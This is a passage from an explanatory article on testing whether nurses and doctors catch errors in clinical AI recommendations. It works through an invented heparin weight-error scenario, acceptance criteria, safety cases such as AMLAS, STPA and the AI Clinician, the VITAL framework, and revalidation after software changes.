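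Studies of customer-service chatbots and similar systems have found related problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform and too rarely frustrated or unclear, so the AI systems under test succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an AI system look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They also revealed different failures from those that people encountered. Because the direction of the error varies with task difficulty, a manufacturer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

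The nearest medical evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean and colleagues, in which simulated users poorly predicted how real people did with a chatbot. This does not show that simulated clinicians would fail in the same way. A model might imitate a nurse's decisions more easily, because a nurse has training and works from a chart, while a member of the public may not know which symptoms matter.

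A model would also probably imitate a nurse badly in this test. The weight scenario measures whether she checks a second page near the end of a night shift. A model that receives the whole record as text has already read the bed-scale weight, and if it has to request the page, doing so takes no effort. It may miss the error for other reasons, but those failures would not show how often a tired nurse skips the check.

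Running the model more often cannot solve this. Ten thousand runs would give a precise estimate of how often that model accepts the overdose, but they would not increase the number of nurses in the confidence-limit formula.

Simulated users can still help the designers prepare. Testing with a model may reveal that the record mistakenly contains two different bed-scale readings, that the software accepts a rate without recording it, or that an instruction has two meanings. The designers can check each of these problems themselves. Using a model to decide which scenarios are hard enough to give to nurses is riskier, because it might leave out a scenario with an error that nurses would accept. Wang and Hu found no general support for using their models even to predict which conditions would make people rely on an AI more.

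## Putting scenario results into the verification file

A reviewer at a regulator or hospital did not see the nurses take the test, so the verification file has to let the reviewer trace each claim back to what the nurses did. The file links every hazard to a measure against it and to the evidence that the measure works.

### One row for the weight error

This row covers the heparin weight scenario. The result and the frequency of wrong weights are invented.

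| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The patient receives 2.2 times the intended dose of heparin |
| Cause | The record holds a weight in pounds as if it were kilograms, and the software uses it |
| Risk control | The nurse compares the weight on the recommendation screen with the bed-scale reading |
| Requirement | Nurses do not start heparin at a rate based on a weight that contradicts the bed scale |
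| Scenario | 80 kg man; "Weight used: 176 kg"; recommended rate 3,168 units/h; end of a night shift |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than 2 of 60 nurses respond unsafely |
| Result (invented) | 9 of 60 started the pump at 3,168 units/h (15%; 95% upper limit about 25%) |
| Remaining risk (invented) | 2 wrong weights per 1,000 recommendations × 15% = 3 overdoses per 10,000, or five or six a year in a hospital that uses the software 50 times a day |
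| Decision | Do not release; change the design and retest |

A reviewer should be able to trace any entry to its supporting records. The entry "9 of 60" should be traceable to each nurse's pump log, the software version, the list of excluded sessions and the dated page on which the manufacturer set the limit. The figure of 2 wrong weights per 1,000 has to come from another source, such as an audit of hospital records.

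Turning a requirement into a scoring rule needs particular attention because a rule can work as written without capturing the requirement. Tan (2026) draws this distinction for checks in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework for using AI in structural engineering. Suppose the heparin testers counted any rate below 1,600 units an hour as safe. A nurse who guessed that the patient weighed 88 kg and set the pump to 1,584 would pass without establishing his weight.

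Tan's case study also shows how to treat missing evidence. In an analysis of part of an aircraft wing, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of the standard set beforehand. Tan referred the question to engineering judgement instead of recording a pass. The heparin testers would face the same choice if the pump log failed for 4 of the 60 nurses. With one unsafe response among the other 56, the true total could be from one to five, so the testers could not tell whether the product met the criterion.

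### Setting the acceptance criterion

A manufacturer that sets the limit after seeing the results can always find a reason to set it just above them. *From model failure to system harm* gives no universal thresholds, because the acceptable rate depends on the intended use, the baseline risk, the alternatives and the staffing. The manufacturer therefore has to choose its own criterion and defend it.

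One option is to allow no unexplained failure on a critical task. This works with 15 nurses and requires the manufacturer to investigate every such failure. However, it produces no failure rate, and explanations are easy to find. A nurse may have been tired, in a hurry or new to the software, but these conditions also occur on wards. The manufacturer should therefore list in advance the few explanations that excuse a failure, such as a test phone that did not ring, and let someone outside the company decide whether one applies.

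A limit on how often nurses accept wrong outputs is more useful for estimating risk. Suppose the manufacturer can tolerate one overdose per 10,000 recommendations from this cause. If 2 in every 1,000 recommendations are based on a wrong weight, nurses may accept at most 5% of those. The criterion in the table is too weak to show that the acceptance rate is this low, because with 2 failures among 60 nurses, the upper confidence limit is about 10%.

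A test in which all 59 nurses catch the error would be enough to support a 5% limit on how often nurses accept it. But if nurses actually accept the error 2% of the time, which is well within the limit, the chance that all 59 catch it is only 30%. A test with 153 nurses that allows up to three failures supports the same limit, and the same product would pass it 63% of the time. A manufacturer that budgets for the smallest possible test may therefore reject a good design. The limit also means little without a description of the scenario, since nurses would accept an error less often if it were easier to catch.

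The manufacturer could instead require nurses with the software to do no worse than nurses without it. This avoids deciding how many overdoses are tolerable, and it accounts for the mistakes people already make. But it needs a control arm and a large sample. If 5% of nurses err in both groups, a test to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points needs about 235 nurses per group for an 80% chance of success.

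The choice of cases matters even more when the product is compared with clinicians working without it. Almost any product would fail if the comparison used only planted-error cases, because nurses without the software never see the planted figure of 3,168. Averaging the results of all cases could let a product pass even if it occasionally caused severe overdoses. A fairer comparison counts only dangerous decisions and weights each type of case by how often it occurs. Even that standard may be low, because unaided clinicians may make many dangerous decisions themselves.

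A manufacturer can use the three criteria together. The heparin manufacturer could set a limit for the weight error, compare dangerous decisions of all kinds with those in the control arm, and investigate every failure under either criterion.

### After a failed scenario

The invented test failed because 9 of 60 nurses started the overdose, and the testers need to know why they did. Suppose the logs and debriefings show that six nurses never opened the bed-scale page, two saw both weights and assumed the scale was faulty, and one thought the rate was too high but believed that only a pharmacist could change it. Moving the bed-scale reading might help the six. It would not help the nurse who lacked authority, because that problem lies in the hospital's rules.

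The manufacturer should change the design before relying on training or warnings. Tan cites a review that found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. The results of the trained physicians in Pakistan are consistent with this. Warnings also lose their effect with use. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that staff accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat.

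A stronger remedy for the heparin software is to withhold the rate until someone weighs the patient again whenever the recorded weight differs from the latest bed-scale reading by more than 10%. Testers can verify this block without nurses by entering pairs of weights. The block will not help when the record has no bed-scale reading, so the nurse's check still matters in those cases.

The retest needs new nurses, because the first 60 now know about the error, and new cases, because the designers may have fitted the remedy to that one patient. The new set could include a patient who arrived from another hospital without a bed-scale reading, and one whose record shows the weight of the bed's previous occupant. It should also repeat the case of a correct but unusual weight, with new details, because the block could delay treatment for a man who does weigh 176 kg. Someone outside the design team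 can keep unused scenarios in reserve for retests.

Suppose 1 of 60 new nurses starts the overdose in the case without a bed-scale reading, which gives an upper limit of 7.7% for the rate at which nurses do so. Suppose the block also stops nine in ten wrong weights, so that 2 per 10,000 recommendations still reach a nurse with the error. At the upper limit, nurses would start about 0.15 overdoses per 10,000 recommendations. If they had gone on accepting 15% of the errors, the figure would have been 0.3, still well below the tolerable rate of 1. Most of the improvement comes from the block, whose effect does not depend on how alert staff are.

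### Why repairing faults is not enough

In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that patching the faults a test reveals does not by itself make a system safer. No test before release can cover the variety of real situations, so some faults will remain, and a patch can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

A manufacturer still has good reasons to repair a fault, but can conclude only a limited amount from the repair. Blocking contradictory weights removes a known route to an overdose, but it doesn't show how nurses would respond to an error in the clotting result or the drug concentration. A file that lists 20 faults, each marked "fixed", shows that the testers were diligent, but a fault they didn't find may still reach a patient.

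Testers can also use a scenario to measure recovery. They could plant an error that no block covers and let the case continue after the pump starts. In the weight scenario, a nurse who notices the error after 20 minutes has given 576 extra units, compared with 10,368 if nobody notices until the next clotting test. The time to discovery therefore belongs in the file beside the acceptance rate. A design change that shortened this time without relying on advance knowledge of the fault would also help with faults that nobody had listed.

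### A short safety case

The results can now support a claim, but "clinicians will catch dangerous recommendations" is too vague to check. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to trace losses, such as harm to the patient, through hazards and safety constraints to design guidelines. One constraint, that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, is sensible but similarly vague. A tester can pass or fail it only if it specifies a number, a group of users and a type of error.

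For the heparin software, a checkable claim would be that ward nurses using version 2 will stop at least 90% of recommendations that exceed the correct rate by half or more. This claim depends on several smaller ones, and for each there is a doubt that could defeat it. The results in the table are again invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the dangerous errors | Hazard analysis, incident reports and a log of the model's mistakes | The software fails in a way that nobody listed |
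| The correct answers are correct | Panel members agreed after answering alone | Other experts would accept the "unsafe" dose |
| Nurses are able to find the errors | All ten pilot nurses found each one with unlimited time | On the ward, they lack the time or the authority to act |
| Nurses stop the errors | 1 of 60 accepted the overdose in the retest | The nurses knew they were in a test, and errors are rarer on the ward |
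| Stopping the recommendation protects the patient | Simulated calls to the pharmacist ended with the right rate | The pharmacist repeats the calculation with the wrong weight |
| The hospital has the product that nurses tested | Matching version numbers and screens | The supplier has changed the model since |

A reviewer should look for the doubt that the evidence addresses least well, which here is probably whether the test results will hold over months of routine use. One scenario also supports a claim about only one type of error, so the manufacturer needs results for the other dangerous errors to support the overall figure of 90%. If the file contains only the weight scenario, the manufacturer has to narrow the claim to wrong weights.

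*From model failure to system harm* describes a review of 1,469 encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of the recommendations (58%) appeared in the final documentation. Some clinicians might have written the same thing unaided, and a recommendation in the notes does not prove that the patient received the treatment. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the software. Even so, given the review's findings, a hospital could not assume that clinicians remove most harmful advice.

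Correct answers are more open to doubt for some drugs than for others. In the 2025 sepsis simulation, an independent panel of intensive-care doctors checked the unsafe doses, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that critics could still call the definition of "unsafe" subjective. An AI trained to improve on current care will sometimes recommend what most doctors would not, and a doctor who rejects that advice might be preventing harm or discarding a better treatment. Heparin dosing by weight is less open to this objection, because a dose calculated for 176 kg is clearly wrong for a patient who weighs 80 kg.

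### The safety case for the AI Clinician

The sepsis researchers had earlier published one of the few worked examples of this kind of argument for a clinical AI, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The paper applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component by linking hazards to requirements and evidence. The AI Clinician learned from intensive-care records by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

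They defined four hazards with the help of expert clinicians and counted how often doctors had made the corresponding unsafe decision in past records:

| Unsafe decision | Decision points where it could occur | Share where clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
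| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose despite adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians for three of the hazards, but the difference was not significant for the third hazard in the table. The researchers then added a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision to the model's reward, choosing the size of the penalty by trial and error, and retrained the model. Their table links each hazard to its clinical effect, its frequency, the change to the model, the new evidence and the remaining uncertainties, much as a row in a verification file should.

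The retraining also illustrates the argument about patches. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model recommended 18,929. The penalty therefore reduced the model's unsafe recommendations by about 6%. The retrained model also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, which would need its own check.

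Those totals do not mean the model would have harmed nearly 19,000 patients, because one patient contributes many decision points and some decisions labelled unsafe were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues noted in their 2022 study that doctors may keep blood pressure high after certain brain bleeds, and the records probably included some patients near the end of life whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat.

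The larger gap here is that no clinician saw the AI's recommendations. The researchers compared them with recorded care, so the case supports a claim about the model but leaves open whether doctors would stop its mistakes. They acknowledge that the tool needs further assessment with the people who would use it. In the records, doctors themselves left very low blood pressure largely untreated at 54% of the relevant decision points, so many of them would probably accept an AI recommendation to do the same. That rate also makes better performance than clinicians a weak acceptance criterion.

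*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a 2023 experiment that used the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. Experts chose 12 of the scenarios to include patients for whom the AI's fluid dose, vasopressor dose or both were similar to what doctors had given. The 2025 simulation tested whether doctors would stop unsafe doses, and they stopped 83% of them.

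But it would be a mistake to multiply the remaining 17% by the retrained model's 1.9% unsafe rate. The researchers wrote extreme doses for the simulation, while most of the unsafe decisions in the records came from leaving low blood pressure largely untreated. A complete case would need doctors' acceptance rate for each of the four hazards.

Hagiwara and colleagues criticise AMLAS on similar grounds. In a comparison of safety methods, they rate its treatment of human-AI interaction as "minimal" and that of STPA, the method they use, as "explicit". The ratings are their own judgement, but the AI Clinician case is consistent with their rating of AMLAS. A manufacturer could use AMLAS for the model and add scenario results to cover the clinician's part.

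### VITAL and the validation of human review

A newer framework explicitly tests the reviewer. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) set out how to validate agentic AI in drug development and clinical trials. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. The work came from AstraZeneca, the research company IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine.

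VITAL rates the risk of a use before counting any protection from human review. The basic score is

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy scores range from 1 for simple retrieval to 10 for a system that changes its own behaviour. The other three factors are multipliers that increase the score if an action is hard to undo, hard to explain or likely to affect patients. The heparin software is not agentic, but the formula can illustrate the idea. Software that gives advice scores 5 for autonomy. Multiplying this by 1.5 for an effect that is hard to reverse, 1.25 for partial transparency and 3 for direct patient care gives about 28, which is in the "very high" band. The organisation considers human review after this calculation, as a control it has to test.

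The formula still gives some credit for human involvement, because advice scores 5 and software that acts by itself scores at least 7. If nurses accept almost all the advice, the difference between the two is mostly nominal. VITAL limits this problem by ranking any use in direct patient care at least "very high", regardless of its score.

Burugupalli and colleagues regard oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to detect that the system left out a document three steps earlier. Similarly, a nurse who sees a heparin rate but not the weight used to calculate it may be unable to detect an error in the weight. The three conditions can be tested by showing or hiding the weight, telling only some nurses that they may hold an infusion without asking anyone, and varying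 the time available for review.

The framework also includes a decision record above the test results. It lists the claims that approval depends on, the unfavourable evidence, the controls that must keep working and the "validity envelope", meaning the system and conditions to which the decision applies. In the heparin file, this record would still show that the first test failed after the second one passed.

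So far, the evidence for VITAL is limited. Its developers reviewed 113 sources, interviewed 18 experts and applied the framework to four uses, such as choosing sites for a clinical trial. Two were real AstraZeneca systems and two were illustrations. None was bedside software, and the published results don't include how many planted errors human reviewers caught. The risk multipliers are illustrative, and when the developers moved them closer together, three of the four uses fell into a lower risk category.

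A planned 12-to-18-month evaluation of VITAL would cover three to five systems in at least two organisations, including AstraZeneca and IQVIA. It may measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk level and how many known types of failure the process detects. For now, VITAL is a reasoned proposal for what to test, and hospitals have no evidence that using it prevents errors.

### When old results stop applying

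A validity envelope is useful only if someone notices when the product leaves it. Software changes often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received version updates. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* recommends logging model versions and repeating validation periodically after updates. The manufacturer should record which scenario results each change could affect, but it does not have to repeat every scenario each time.

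| Change | Why an old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It makes different errors, or so few that staff stop checking | Measure its errors again and plant the new ones |
| Screen | The clue to an error has moved or disappeared | Scenarios in which nurses need that clue |
| Users | Agency nurses may not know the protocol or the usual doses | The main scenarios with the new group |
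| Setting | The ward has no pharmacist at night or more patients per nurse | The same cases under the new conditions |
| Source of data | A new record system sends weights in pounds | The hazard analysis, then any scenarios it adds |

Changes to the model cause the most difficulty. If the screen and users stay the same, the acceptance rate for an old planted error may still be a good estimate for that error, although a long run of correct advice from the better model could raise it. The rate cannot be applied to a new type of error. FDA may not ask for new human factors data after such a change, as its lesion-detection example shows, but the safety case still depends on how often users accept the changed model's errors.

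Results can also go out of date even if the software isn't updated. *From model failure to system harm* describes a risk model in US veterans' hospitals whose alerts became less accurate over time. Nurses also come to trust the software or lose practice in calculating doses. The file should therefore give a date for the next review as well as a list of changes that trigger one.

VITAL suggests a way to test whether such rules work. Assessors would apply the framework before and after prepared changes, without knowing which changes should matter. Good rules would require new tests after a change to the reviewer's position in the workflow, but not after a trivial one. The same exercise would suit a hospital's change committee.

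### What a hospital can reuse

*From model failure to system harm* assigns developers responsibility for the model's data, versions and known limitations, because they know its weaknesses. Hospitals know their wards, so they are responsible for local validation, workflow, monitoring and the response to incidents. Clinicians need time to check the model's output, the authority to override it and usable information about its uncertainty.

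Hospitals will also have legal duties once the postponed parts of the EU AI Act apply. According to *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, they must name qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system and give those staff the authority and technical means to deactivate it. Patients may assume that someone has already done this work. In *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022), 26 patients, staff, developers and regulators discussed an AI infusion pump, and one patient said that many people would trust a new technology simply because the National Health Service had approved it.

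A manufacturer can make local testing much cheaper by supplying the scenarios with their correct answers, scoring rules, working conditions and results, including the failed ones. The hospital loads the cases into a training copy of its own record system and adapts the drug protocol, the units, the staffing and the number of clicks to the bed-scale page. It should keep at least one case as close as possible to the original, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the hospital or from the rewritten case. The manufacturer needs several equivalent versions and must keep them out of public documents, or nurses may see the answers before the test.

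A local sample will usually be too small to confirm the manufacturer's rate, but it can be large enough to contradict that rate. In the invented retest, 1 of 60 nurses accepted the overdose, with an upper limit of 7.7%. If 1 of 15 nurses at the hospital accepts it, the results are compatible. If 4 of 15 accept it, the hospital should investigate before using the software, because even at a true rate of 7.7%, four or more acceptances would occur only about 2% of the time. The cause may be local, such as a record system that hides the bed-scale reading behind another login.

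Hospitals can also send their results back to the manufacturer. If ten hospitals each tested 15 nurses on the same case, the manufacturer would get 150 more responses and could see how much the acceptance rate varies between hospitals, which a single test centre cannot show.
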